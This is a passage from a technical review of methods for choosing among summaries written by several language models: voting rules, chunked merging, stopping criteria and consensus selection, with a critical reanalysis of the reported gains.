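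Results on summaries are also mixed. Nguyen and colleagues compared votes by three small open models with human ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order. The vote agreed with the human ratings better than the best single judge did on accuracy (0.84 against 0.78), but worse on coverage (0.76 against 0.85) and coherence (0.57 against 0.76).

### Majority rules and tie-breakers

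The rule that turns votes into a choice can matter as much as the votes. With two voters, the majority rule of Fang and colleagues selects the designated model's summary by default unless both voters prefer the other one.

Suppose that the system replaces the default summary only if two voters both prefer the other one, and that each voter independently picks the better summary 70% of the time. When the default is better, the system makes the right choice 91% of the time, because it errs only if both voters are wrong. When the other summary is better, both voters have to be right, which happens 49% of the time. If each model writes the better summary equally often, the average is exactly 70%, so the second voter does not improve accuracy. This holds at any accuracy and any correlation between the voters, because correlation raises the chance that both are right and the chance that both are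 wrong by the same amount. It assumes that voters are equally accurate whichever model wrote the better summary. If each model always voted for its own summary, the two would never agree and the system would always keep the default.

The second voter makes the system less likely to abandon the default, which helps if the default model is usually better. In the earlier example, model A wrote the better summary for 80% of documents, and a single judge with 70% accuracy did worse than always using A. With A as the default, two such voters choose the better summary 83% of the time if their errors are independent, and 75% of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.6. With the weaker model as the default and independent errors, they choose the better summary only 57% of the time. The choice of default therefore affects the result more than the second vote does.

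With more voters, one summary can lead without a strict majority. If five voters split 2–1–1–1, the default wins, even if another summary has twice as many votes. A plurality rule, which keeps the summary with the most votes, avoids this but lets a summary win with little support.

Voting on ratings can also override a judge that has found a real error. Nguyen and colleagues' voting rule takes the most common of three ratings, or the middle one if all three differ. In the bridge story, candidate C wrongly says that the county will pay the full bill. If two judges miss this error and rate C's accuracy 5 while the third rates it 2, the vote gives 5, whereas the average would be 4.

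A veto would use the lowest rating instead. If each of three judges independently catches 60% of false statements, at least one judge catches 94% of them and a majority catches 65%. But a veto also rejects more accurate summaries. If each judge wrongly flags 10% of them, a veto by any one judge rejects 27%, compared with 3% for a majority. These rejections do less harm when the pool has several accurate candidates than when it has two.

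### Documents split into chunks

When a document is too long for one request, a system can split it into chunks, summarize each chunk and then summarize the summaries. Fang and colleagues used chunks of 4,000 characters, so the average scientific paper in their tests would be split into about nine. In the procedure they describe, the models write candidate summaries of each chunk and the selector picks one. The second pass takes only the chosen summaries, joined together, as input.

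If the chosen summary of one chunk leaves out the bus diversion, the second pass cannot recover it except by guessing. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) states the general rule, known as the data processing inequality, for AI systems that store compressed text. Let *X* be the source, *Z* a summary made from *X* alone, and *A* the answer to some question about the source. Then

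*I*(*A*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *X*)

where *I* is the amount of information that one thing carries about another. The same limit applies to each later summary made only from the previous one.

If a selector is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all nine choices right for a nine-chunk document only 13% of the time (0.8 to the ninth power). On average, 1.8 of the choices are wrong. The loss in quality may still be small. If the two candidates for each chunk differ in quality by 0.10, each mistake lowers the quality of a ninth of the material by 0.10. The average loss is then 1.8 × 0.10 / 9 = 0.02, the same as for a single choice with 80% accuracy. It is smaller still if most mistakes involve candidates that are nearly equal. The 13% figure matters when one wrong choice is enough to spoil the result, for instance if the worse candidate for each chunk contains a false statement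 and the reader needs every statement to be true.

This calculation treats the chunks as separate, but often they aren't. Suppose the second chunk of a long council report mentions a weight limit on Station Road, and the eighth says that buses will use that road. A judge that reads only the second chunk has little reason to prefer the candidate summary that includes the weight limit.

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, measured this kind of loss in question answering. They had the model gpt-6-luna shorten passages to about a quarter of their length by keeping the sentences that one question required. Its accuracy on that question was 11.4 percentage points higher than after random deletion, but it was no higher on other questions about the same passage. Restoring some of the deleted evidence recovered far more of the lost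 answers than adding the same number of irrelevant sentences.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, separate the losses in such a pipeline. They write the final score, as a fraction of the ideal, as the product of three fractions:

- what is still achievable after splitting, given perfect results for each chunk and a perfect merging step
- what the actual merging step keeps of that
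- what remains when real chunk results replace the perfect ones.

If each of the three fractions is 90%, the final score is 73% of the ideal. A selector's mistakes on chunks lower the third fraction, and a better selector cannot raise the other two.

Splitting a document into chunks can still work better than processing it in a single pass. Xu and colleagues prove that splitting is better beyond some length if a single model's loss grows faster than linearly with input length and each chunk adds at most a fixed loss. In their retrieval tests with GPT-4o and other models from 2024, accuracy dropped rapidly beyond tens of thousands of tokens. With models that handle long inputs better, documents would have to be longer before splitting helped.

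In news summarization, merging alone has lost key facts. Pratapa and Mitamura (2025), in *Scaling Multi-Document Event Summarization*, summarized collections of roughly 100 documents with Llama 3.1 and two other open model families. The best intermediate stage contained more of the reference summary's key facts than the final summary did, and often more than a summary written from the full text. Repeated merging tended to remove names and numbers. In a blind comparison of 62 examples, the merged summaries were rated worst 44 times, although the only rater was the paper's first author. The experiments didn't use a selector, so a selector's mistakes would add to this loss.

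Merging can also add false statements. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) gave Llama 3.1 both the summaries it was merging and passages from the source. For one novel, the share of claims that the book supported rose from 59% to 73%. Those percentages fit 13 and 16 claims out of 22, so the difference may be only three claims. Across 194 books, a score that compares facts with a human-written summary rose from 42.2 to 45.6. Replacing the summaries with source passages lowered that score to 23.5, apparently because the passages focused on minor details.

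Other systems look specifically for omissions. *LongSumEval* (2026) gives the writing model the source again with a list of questions that its summary failed to answer. *ReadingMachine* (2026) tracks individual points through the process and reinserts those that the summaries dropped. It had to reinsert many, which suggests that a model does not reliably detect its own omissions.

Some systems instead keep one running summary and rewrite it after each chunk. *ConCise* (2026) argues that the earliest facts are the most likely to be lost because they go through the most rewrites. If each rewrite keeps a fact with a probability of 90%, a fact from the first of nine chunks has only a 43% chance of surviving the eight later rewrites. *MaxIM* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, the total information lost after *t* updates is at most *t* times the largest loss allowed in a single update.

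### Feedback between rounds

Another round of writing can fix omissions if the summarizing models are given the source again, as they are in Fang and colleagues' system. But they are also given earlier summaries, and may copy a false statement from them.

Suppose a writer working from the source alone makes a particular mistake 10% of the time, and a writer who has seen the mistake in an earlier summary repeats it 50% of the time. If the selector picks a summary with the mistake and the system passes it to two writers, there is a 25% chance that both new candidates contain it, compared with 1% if both writers had worked from the source alone. When both contain it, even an oracle selector can't avoid the mistake. Consensus selection would favor it, and the voters would have no correct version to compare it with.

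Fang and colleagues pass even rejected summaries to the next round, so a correct choice in the first round doesn't stop a mistake from spreading. With the same invented figures and two writers, at least one first-round summary contains the mistake 19% of the time, and both second-round summaries contain it 5.6% of the time. The outcome could be better if an accurate summary helps the other writer correct itself. The researchers' three-round runs generally scored below their one-round runs, which is consistent with mistakes spreading but doesn't establish the cause.

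Related work points to the same risk. *Parallel LLM Reasoning for Bias-Resilient, Robust Conceptual Abstraction* (2026) describes how ideas found early in a long analysis shape how later material is read, so that minor themes disappear. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026), AI agents that worked from model-written summaries of their earlier steps answered more readily and were right less often. Some of those summaries stated ambiguous findings as definite.

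### When to stop

A system with several rounds needs a stopping rule. Fang and colleagues' centralized version stops once the judge's stated confidence reaches a threshold. This rule is hard to trust unless the confidence is calibrated, meaning that choices made with a confidence of 8 out of 10, for example, are right about 80% of the time. A judge that gives 8 or 9 for almost everything will end almost every run after one round, however often it is wrong.

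Even a calibrated judge may stop the process at the wrong time, because its confidence is about which summary is best, and the best may still be poor. It can be very confident that a bad summary beats a terrible one, and the process then ends with the bad one. When two summaries are equally excellent, its confidence should be low, which triggers another round with nothing to gain.

Repeated checks also raise the chance of accepting an inadequate summary. If an inadequate summary has a 20% chance of passing in any one round and the checks are independent, the chance that one passes at some point in three rounds is 49%.

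Agreement between voters can be used instead as a sign that a verdict is right, but shared errors make it less reliable. Two voters with 70% accuracy and independent errors are right 84% of the time when they agree. With an error correlation of 0.6, that drops to 74%. In Kohli's main test, unanimous verdicts by the nine judges were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Unanimity was still somewhat informative, since the majority was wrong 37% of the time when any judge disagreed.

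Nguyen and colleagues set the passing mark for their revision procedure at 4 out of 5 and allowed up to three rounds. Most first drafts already passed, so average ratings across all summaries rose by no more than 0.5%. Among the CNN news summaries that first failed, the average accuracy rating rose from 3.20 to 4.25. The procedure itself produces some of that rise, because it keeps revising until the same judge gives a higher rating. Human raters provide better evidence. They preferred the revised version overall in 89% of comparisons and for coverage in 97%, but for accuracy in 62% and for clarity in 46%.

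The same stopping rule would be much less useful for long government reports, because a high coverage rating on those is almost no help in deciding whether another round is needed. The three judges' coverage ratings had rank correlations with human ratings of between −0.31 and −0.06, and averaging the judges' ratings raised the correlation only to 0.02.

A developer could check whether a judge's confidence is worth using by testing the judge on a small set of documents for which people have already picked the better summary. If the judge is right more often when its confidence is higher, the developer can use the results to set the threshold, even if the confidence isn't calibrated. Without such a set, a fixed number of rounds at least keeps the amount of computation predictable.

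## Experiments with several writing models and a model that chooses

Fang and colleagues tried both a central judge and a vote among the writing models on 2,261 long documents. Both the original December 2024 release and the September 2025 revision report gains of up to three times over single models. Selection can account for only a small part of those gains. Later experiments provide more evidence on whether a pool should mix several models or resample the best one.

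### How the system ran

In the main experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini wrote the candidate summaries. The system chose a summary for each 4,000-character chunk and joined the chosen summaries. In a second pass, it split the joined text into chunks again and summarized those. The prompt in both passes asked for around 160 words per chunk.

In the central design, GPT-3.5 was both one of the two writers and the only judge. Neither the judge's prompt nor the voting prompt included any criterion for the best summary, such as coverage or faithfulness. When the two votes split in a one-round run, GPT-3.5's summary won.

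In runs of up to three rounds, the models wrote again if the vote was split or if the central judge's confidence rating was low or unreadable.

In the second pass, the judge's prompt presents the joined chunk summaries as the "original text". The judge making the final choice does not receive the document, so it cannot detect a false statement introduced by a chunk summary.

The researchers tested the system on 1,288 scientific papers, averaging 5,950 words, and 973 government reports, averaging 7,379 words. The reports' human-written reference summaries averaged 571 words, and the papers' abstracts averaged 164. For comparison, the researchers also ran four models alone, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, which wrote no summaries for the main system.

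| Setup | Papers: ROUGE-1 | Papers: BLEU-1 | Reports: ROUGE-1 | Reports: BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B alone | 0.180 | 0.084 | 0.403 | 0.242 |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 0.193 | 0.093 | 0.390 | 0.226 |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 0.217 | 0.108 | 0.384 | 0.224 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.165 | 0.073 | 0.372 | 0.211 |
| Central judge, one round | 0.333 | 0.219 | 0.479 | 0.485 |
| Central judge, up to three rounds | 0.329 | 0.217 | 0.468 | 0.470 |
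| Voting, one round | 0.339 | 0.224 | 0.468 | 0.477 |
| Voting, up to three rounds | 0.313 | 0.200 | 0.447 | 0.458 |

### The claim of a threefold gain

The threefold gain is in BLEU-1 on scientific papers, which rises from 0.073 for GPT-4o to 0.224 for one-round voting. But GPT-4o was not one of the writing models. Compared with GPT-4o mini, the better of the two writing models on papers, BLEU-1 doubles and ROUGE-1 rises by 56%. On government reports, the best ROUGE-1 score is 23% above that of GPT-3.5, the better writing model on those reports.

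Even these smaller gains are too large to come from selection. As shown earlier, a perfect selector gains only half the average gap between two summaries over a random pick. On papers, the two writing models alone had a mean ROUGE-1 of 0.205. Selection could raise this to 0.339 only if the two summaries of each paper differed by at least 0.268 on average, which is more than either model's average score. The worse summary of each paper would then average only 0.071, and the selector would have to pick the higher-scoring summary every time without a reference. A selector with 70% accuracy at every gap would need an average gap of 0.67, which is impossible because the two models' average scores add up to only 0.41.

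A better explanation is that the single models' texts were much longer. Fang and colleagues state in both versions that the final summary for a single model is a concatenation of its chunk summaries, which suggests that it had no second pass. An average paper makes about nine chunks, and nine summaries of 160 words come to 1,440 words. If such a text contained every word of a 164-word abstract, its ROUGE-1 score would still be only 2 × 164 / (1,440 + 164), or 0.20. The four single models scored between 0.165 and 0.217, about as high as texts of that length can score. (They can slightly exceed 0.20 because papers vary in length and models may write less than requested.)

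The second pass removes most of this handicap. The 1,440 words fill two or three chunks, so the final summary should have roughly 400 words, which raises the highest possible ROUGE-1 score to 0.58. For an average government report, the twelve chunk summaries total about 1,900 words, and a second pass would reduce them to about 480, close to the length of the references. The system's scores of 0.447 to 0.479 are consistent with this, since one 160-word summary could hardly score above 0.44 against a 571-word reference.

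For summaries of papers, the gain barely depended on which model was the central judge. One-round ROUGE-1 scores were 0.333 with GPT-3.5, 0.330 with GPT-4o mini and 0.327 with GPT-4o, all more than 0.10 above the better writer alone. If the gain came from choosing well, it should also depend on which model chooses.

Fang and colleagues also gave the system only the first 1,500 words of each paper. Its one-round ROUGE-1 scores were 0.369 and 0.379, higher than with the whole paper. A shorter input leads to a shorter final summary, closer to the length of an abstract, though introductions also resemble abstracts in content.

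The role of length and the second pass is inferred from the settings and scores. Running one writing model alone through both passes would test this inference, but neither version reports such a run. Without one, the experiment can't show whether selection helped, or by how much.

### Changing the judge, the writers and the number of rounds

The comparisons between versions of the system are more informative, because every version had the second pass. The choice of judge made more difference on government reports than on papers. On the reports, ROUGE-1 was 0.479 with GPT-3.5 as the judge, 0.461 with GPT-4o and 0.439 with GPT-4o mini. GPT-3.5's choices scored highest, although GPT-4o is generally the strongest of the three models.

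GPT-3.5 may have done better as a judge only because it tended to pick its own summaries and those matched the references better. The voting runs support this. When Fang and colleagues made GPT-4o mini the tie-breaker instead of GPT-3.5, ROUGE-1 fell from 0.468 to 0.438 on reports and from 0.339 to 0.326 on papers. The writers, voters and prompts were the same, so apart from random variation the only difference was whose summary won a split vote. Always using GPT-3.5, with two passes and no selector, might therefore have scored as well as the whole system.

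The same explanation would cover two other results. Adding GPT-4o as a third writer lowered ROUGE-1 in all four one-round comparisons with GPT-3.5 as judge or tie-breaker:

| Design | Papers: two writers | Papers: three writers | Reports: two writers | Reports: three writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central judge | 0.333 | 0.329 | 0.479 | 0.460 |
| Voting | 0.339 | 0.309 | 0.468 | 0.451 |

Fang and colleagues suggest that a third model adds noise and clashing styles. If GPT-3.5's summaries matched the references best, a third writer would also hurt results by making the system less likely to choose them. The effect would be larger with voting, because two of three votes are now enough to overrule GPT-3.5, while with two writers the vote had to be unanimous.

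More rounds did not help either. In the main experiment, one round beat three on every measure, in both designs and on both kinds of document. With the other judges, the differences were mostly small, and some favored one round while others favored three. The researchers suspect that each model writes much the same summary every time, which would explain why extra rounds don't improve the scores but not why they lower them. Here too, the drop was larger for voting (0.026 on papers and 0.021 on reports) than for the central judge (0.004 and 0.011). In a one-round vote, GPT-3.5 wins every split, while in a three-round run a split leads to new summaries, which gives GPT-4o mini a chance to win.

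A further test varied the prompts as well as the models. Each model wrote one summary under instructions to be coherent and another under instructions to be precise, which made four candidates. The summaries chosen by the central judge had a ROUGE-1 score of 0.355 on papers and 0.482 on reports. Both scores are slightly above the main results, but this test covered only 15 documents of each kind, compared with all 2,261 in the main test.

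### What the two designs cost

The token totals (input and output together) for the main experiment were:

| Design | One round | Up to three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Central judge | 84 million | 236 million |
| Voting | 141 million | 409 million |

If these totals cover all 2,261 documents, a one-round run used about 37,000 tokens per document with a central judge and 62,000 with voting, or about two thirds more. Voting's ROUGE-1 score was 0.006 higher than the central judge's on papers but 0.011 lower on reports, so the extra tokens brought no consistent gain.

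The difference in input between the central and voting designs grows with the number of models. Both judging prompts include the text as well as the summaries, so with *k* models, the central design sends the text to a model *k* + 1 times per round and the voting design sends it 2*k* times. With two models, this means three times for the central design and four for voting; with five, it means six and ten. Each voter also receives all *k* summaries, so the total number of summaries sent to voters rises with the square of *k*. Judging produces little output in either design, because each judge returns only a label and at most a confidence rating.

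### The check against human readers

In a small test with people in the 2024 version, seven raters scored ten pairs of summaries of scientific papers for coherence, conciseness and fluency. GPT-3.5 wrote one summary in each pair and GPT-4o mini wrote the other, and the raters did not know which was which. But the raters were authors on the paper and close associates, and they could not judge coverage or faithfulness because they did not see the source text.

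The system's choice matched the raters' averaged preference in six of the ten pairs. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.2. Random choices would match in at least six pairs 38% of the time. On conciseness alone, the system matched the raters in eight pairs and κ was 0.6, but the raters' average scores were tied in two of those eight. Fang and colleagues counted ties as a preference for GPT-3.5, which the system had also chosen both times.

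The raters preferred GPT-4o mini's summary in seven of the ten pairs, while the selector chose each model five times. Always choosing GPT-4o mini would have agreed with the raters more often than the selector did. Their preference also conflicts with the ROUGE scores, which were higher with GPT-3.5 as the default. Ten pairs are too few to establish which model wrote better summaries, but nothing in them suggests that the selector chose better than a fixed rule. The 2025 version omits this test, although its introduction still says that the best method agrees with human judgments.

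### A larger system with quizzes and reviewers

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Summarize by Learning to Quiz*, built SummQ, a system in which choosing a summary is one step among several. Three copies of GPT-4o each draft a summary. One agent (a model with an assigned role) merges the drafts, another picks the best draft, and the three writers vote between the merged text and the chosen draft. Other agents write a quiz of 30 questions about the document, and an "examinee" tries to answer them using only the summary. Reviewers look for errors and omissions, and debate any problem that only one of them raised. All this feedback goes into the next round.

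On the same collection of government reports, SummQ reached a ROUGE-1 score of 0.528 with three agents in each role and 0.487 with one. Wang and colleagues compare these scores with 0.479 for Fang and colleagues' system, which combines GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, and with single calls to GPT-4o (0.314), o3 (0.383), GPT-4.1 (0.408) and GPT-5 (0.415). These scores do not show that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini together summarize better than GPT-5, because the single-call summaries may have been too short. In SummQ's tests on film scripts, a single GPT-4o call produced about 230 tokens, or around 170 words. If the single-call summaries of government reports were that short, they would score only about 0.46 against the 571-word references even if every word matched. Fang and colleagues' single-model summaries were probably too long for the references. Either mismatch lowers the single-model scores and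 makes the larger system look better by comparison.

SummQ's own variants avoid the comparison with a single call. On film scripts, ROUGE-1 rose with the number of agents in each role and, at first, with the number of rounds:

| Number | ROUGE-1 with that many agents per role (three rounds) | ROUGE-1 with that many rounds (three agents per role) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| 2 | 0.405 | 0.406 |
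| 3 | 0.416 | 0.416 |
| 4 | 0.418 | 0.416 |
| 5 | 0.425 | 0.415 |

The second and third rounds helped in SummQ, unlike in Fang and colleagues' system. SummQ's writers receive a list of specific problems, whereas Fang and colleagues' writers receive only the earlier summaries. The quiz also seems to help, since removing it lowered ROUGE-1 by 0.050 with one agent per role and by 0.021 with three. None of these tests removes the choice between drafts, so they don't measure what selection contributes.

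The cost per film script was $0.18 for a single GPT-4o call, $1.95 for SummQ with one agent per role and $14.45 with three. The larger version of SummQ costs 80 times as much as a single call. It costs over seven times as much as the smaller version and scores 0.023 higher on ROUGE-1.

Wang and colleagues also had five PhD students compare summaries of 20 research papers, with the papers available. The students preferred SummQ's summary to GPT-4o's in 88% of comparisons and to o3's in 82%. But SummQ's summaries averaged 2,084 words, against 1,450 for o3 and 982 for GPT-4o. After GPT-4o shortened SummQ's summaries to an average of 1,573 words, the preference rates fell to 65% and 60%. The shortened summaries were still 60% longer than GPT-4o's, so length may explain some of the remaining lead over GPT-4o. They were only 8% longer than o3's, so the result against o3 is more convincing.

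### Mixing models or resampling the best one

A developer who wants several candidate summaries can ask several models for one each or ask the best model several times. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) argued for using several models. In its system, several models answer a request and another model merges their answers into a new one. Six open models combined this way scored higher than GPT-4o, with 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a GPT-4-based judge compares answers to general requests with answers written by GPT-4.

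*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with a simpler version of the same method and added a comparison that the original lacked, with repeated samples from a single model. Using the same merging model, answers from six different models scored 59.1%, while six samples from the best of them, WizardLM, scored 65.7%. WizardLM alone scored 53.1% and the other five between 25.4% and 43.9%, so mixing models meant replacing five of the WizardLM samples with answers from weaker models.

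To separate the effects of quality and variety, Li and colleagues tried more than 70 combinations of models and sampling settings on tests of general knowledge, code and mathematics. Each helped when the other stayed the same, but quality helped more. Increasing the answers' average quality by one standard deviation raised the merged answer's accuracy by 2.6 to 4.7 percentage points, depending on the test. The same increase in variety raised it by 1.4 to 2.8 points.

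Mixing models worked best when they were about equally good. On general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B both scored about 66% alone. Merging six answers from Llama gave 71.3%, six from Qwen gave 69.0%, and three from each gave 70.7%. Using only Llama's answers gave the best result, but a user without labels could not have known that. Picking one of the two models at random and merging six of its answers would average 70.1%, slightly less than mixing. In another test, the researchers first merged 30 answers from Qwen. Adding Llama's answers raised accuracy by about 2 points, while adding answers from a model 5 points weaker than Qwen lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

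These tests involved merging, where a poor answer can spoil the result. A selector can ignore a poor candidate, so it might benefit more from variety. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, express this as the share of the headroom that a selector must capture before a mixed pool beats the best model alone:

required share = (best model's average − pool's average) / (oracle's average − pool's average)

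If a pool of models averages 0.58, the best model scores 0.62 and the oracle scores 0.68, the selector must capture 40% of the gap between the pool average and the oracle to match the best model. In a pilot with eight tasks, the estimated share required was about 57%.

Their main experiment had 42 tasks, six of them summarization tasks such as writing a crisis brief from board papers or condensing several legal opinions. Three outside models (Claude Sonnet, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3) compared the candidates in pairs and picked a winner. The same three then compared the winner with a single answer from Claude Opus. This design favors the selector, because judges who have just picked an answer for some quality will probably like it for the same quality again. The researchers therefore repeated the final comparison with two judges that had taken no part in the selection. A win rate of 0.5 means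 no better than Opus alone:

| Writers | How the system chose | Win rate, same judges | Win rate, new judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Outside judges | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku | Outside judges | 0.929 | 0.726 |
| Opus three times | Outside judges | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Vote among the writers | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Merging by Claude Sonnet | 0.179 | 0.312 |

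With the new judges, the first pool's lead over 0.5 shrank by almost two thirds, but the order of the designs hardly changed. Outside judges did better than a vote among the writers, which was Fang and colleagues' voting design with three newer models. Merging did worst, and under the original judges it lost to selection on all 42 tasks.

Resampling Opus gained nothing because the three answers were too similar. The new judges rated every comparison involving them a tie. This may partly reflect how often the judges gave ties overall, which was in 77% of comparisons for one and 50% for the other. SimCLS raised ROUGE-1 by choosing among summaries from one model, so such summaries can differ by other measures.

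The comparison with Opus also doesn't show whether selection does better than always using Gemini. If the judges generally prefer Gemini's answers to Opus's, that would give a high win rate without any selection. Maryanskyy and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison with the strongest model in the pool might give different figures. A preference for Gemini could also explain why the win rate rose in the second row, where the much weaker Haiku replaced GPT-5.4. The researchers suggest instead that a weak candidate makes the best one easier to recognize. No people rated any of the answers. The original judges seldom agreed with one another about the first pool (average κ 0.095), with win rates ranging from 0.595 for DeepSeek to 0.958 for Sonnet.

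SummQ allows a rough comparison between mixing models and using copies of one model for summarization. On film scripts, three copies of GPT-4o scored 0.416 on ROUGE-1, and three mixtures of GPT-4o with newer models scored 0.481 to 0.494. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to the models' complementary strengths. But three copies of GPT-4.1 scored 0.492, so nearly all the gain on this measure could come from using better models. The mixtures did beat the GPT-4.1 copies on the other measures. On ROUGE-L, which counts words that appear in the same order as in the reference, they scored 0.214 to 0.229, against 0.190. The researchers did not report a score for three copies of GPT-5, which was in the best mixture.

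The measured benefit of mixing candidates from different models depends heavily on the baseline. In *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, Kim (2026) had a model answer questions after reading candidate answers from two other models. On one set of 100 questions, accuracy with two different candidates was 9.3 percentage points higher than with one candidate shown twice, but only 1.0 point higher than with one candidate shown once, and 3.0 points lower than with no candidates. The last two differences are within the margin of error.

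In a second experiment, on 200 questions, Kim used three stronger models to write the candidates. The answering model was right 46.5% of the time with no candidates, 55.3% with one and 62.0% with all three. More than half of the 15.5-point gain came from seeing one answer by a stronger model. *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026) adds that the best set of writing models also depends on the model that combines their answers. In its tests on reasoning questions, choosing writing models for accuracy alone or variety alone often missed the best set.

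## Experiments that choose the candidate closest to the others

Consensus selection assumes that a statement a model repeats in most of its summaries of a document probably comes from the document. In experiments, the most typical candidate has usually beaten a random pick, but by much less than an oracle's pick would.

### Why agreement can stand in for a reference

A reference is one person's attempt at a summary, and the bridge story showed how much a score can depend on who wrote it. It would be better to compare each candidate with summaries by many people and average the results. A system that has no human summaries can use the model's other candidates in their place. This is minimum Bayes risk selection, where "risk" is the statistical term for expected loss. It keeps the candidate with the highest average similarity to the others:

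score of candidate *i* = [sum of *u*(*i*, *j*) over all other candidates *j*] / (*k* − 1)

Here *k* is the size of the pool and *u* is any measure of how alike two texts are, such as ROUGE or BERTScore.

The earlier example counted shared words, but counting shared statements makes it clearer what the rule rewards. Candidate A contains four statements (the closure, its dates, the rust, and the county paying half). B contains only the closure. C contains the closure, the dates, the rust, the buses, and the false statement that the county will pay the full bill. Doubling the number of shared statements and dividing by the combined number gives these similarities:

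| Candidate | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Similarity to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.40 | – | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.33 | – | 0.50 |

The rule keeps A. If B also contained the false statement about the full bill, the averages would become 0.50 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.62 for C. The rule would then keep C, although neither A nor C had changed.

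With this measure, adding a statement to a candidate raises its score if the share of other candidates containing the statement is more than half the candidate's current score. (This is exact when the other candidates are all the same length.) For a candidate with a score of 0.50, the threshold is 25%. If there are 20 other candidates, adding a false statement that eight of them contain (40%) would raise the score, while adding a true detail that only two contain (10%) would lower it. Consensus selection therefore fails when many candidates contain the same hallucination (a statement the model made up) or when a good candidate includes a correct but unusual detail.

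Research on question answering gives some idea of how often agreed answers are wrong. In *NoisyCoconut* (2026), error rates were typically 40% to 70% when a model's lines of reasoning mostly disagreed, and generally below 15% when they all agreed. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four models from different families was unanimous and wrong on 6 of 198 difficult science questions and none of 530 mathematics problems. Two of the six were not genuine shared errors, and in the other four the models had all relied on the same convention or rule of thumb. Models from different companies also make the same mistakes, as Hossain and colleagues found for judges. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found 15 questions that both GPT-4.1 and a Claude Haiku model got wrong. The two chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as often as chance would predict.

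Samples from a single model can also agree on an error simply because the model tends to produce it. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) separates a model's stable preference for a wrong answer from any further dependence between its samples. The preference alone is enough to make a majority vote wrong. If a model puts the same false statement into 60% of its summaries of a document, the statement will appear in most of the summaries in 73% of pools of nine and 95% of pools of 65.

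### What the theory guarantees

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, derive a limit on how far the chosen text can fall short of the best possible one. They define the best text as the one with the highest average similarity to what people would write. With probability at least 1 − δ,

shortfall ≤ 3√(ln(1/δ)/*n*) + (36/*n*)√(*d* ln *d*) + 2*W*

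where *n* is the number of samples. The proof rests on several assumptions:

- Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and is the inner product of two embeddings, which are lists of *d* numbers that represent the texts (*d* is at least 4). BERTScore's usual form qualifies, according to Ichihara and colleagues, but several leading translation metrics do not.
- Texts that lie close together under some measure of distance also receive similar scores.
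- The samples are random draws from the model, and the same texts serve as both candidates and stand-ins for references.

*W* is the Wasserstein distance between the model's summaries and people's summaries, roughly the average distance that texts would have to move to turn one collection into the other. For large *n*, the rest of the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving it takes about four times as many samples. Extra samples do not change *W*, the term that accounts for shared hallucinations. An imperfect similarity measure adds another term that extra samples cannot remove.

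The limit is too loose to help anyone choose a pool size. The shortfall can never exceed 1, but with embeddings of 768 numbers (a common size), δ = 5% and *W* = 0, the limit stays above 1 until the pool reaches about 2,900 samples. It therefore guarantees nothing for the pools of 8 to 64 used in actual experiments. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved the limit tight, and they tested it in simulations, not on real language tasks. The result is useful in practice because it separates the error that more samples can fix from the rest.

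### Asking a model for the most typical summary

Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, replaced the similarity formula with a prompt that showed a model all its own answers and asked it to pick the one most consistent with the majority. They argued that a model can detect agreement more easily than it can judge quality. On school mathematics problems, where a program can count matching answers, this method was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 90.4% for choosing the most common answer.

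Google's PaLM 2-L wrote eight candidate summaries of each document and then chose among them. The documents were government reports of about 7,900 words, with reference summaries of about 500 words, and TV episode transcripts of about 5,600 words, with reference summaries of about 100 words.

| Method | Reports: ROUGE-1 | Reports: BERTScore | Transcripts: ROUGE-1 | Transcripts: BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
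| Random candidate | 38.5 | 62.6 | 30.2 | 58.6 |
| One summary, always using the most probable token | 38.8 | 62.7 | 30.6 | 58.7 |
| "Most consistent" of eight | 40.2 | 62.8 | 31.7 | 58.3 |
| "Most detailed" of eight | 42.4 | 63.2 | 33.0 | 58.3 |
| Oracle | 46.1 | 64.7 | 36.9 | 60.6 |

Asking for the most consistent summary captured 22% of the headroom on ROUGE-1 for both reports and transcripts. On BERTScore, it captured 10% for reports and did slightly worse than a random pick for transcripts. The order of the candidates in the prompt made little difference. Over five random orders, the standard deviation of ROUGE-1 was 0.1 for reports and 0.3 for transcripts.

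Scores on transcripts stopped improving after five samples. Chen and colleagues suggest that PaLM 2-L had trouble with longer prompts and counted imperfectly. Its accuracy on the mathematics problems also fell when the number of samples rose from 8 to 16. A similarity formula would not have trouble with long prompts or counting.

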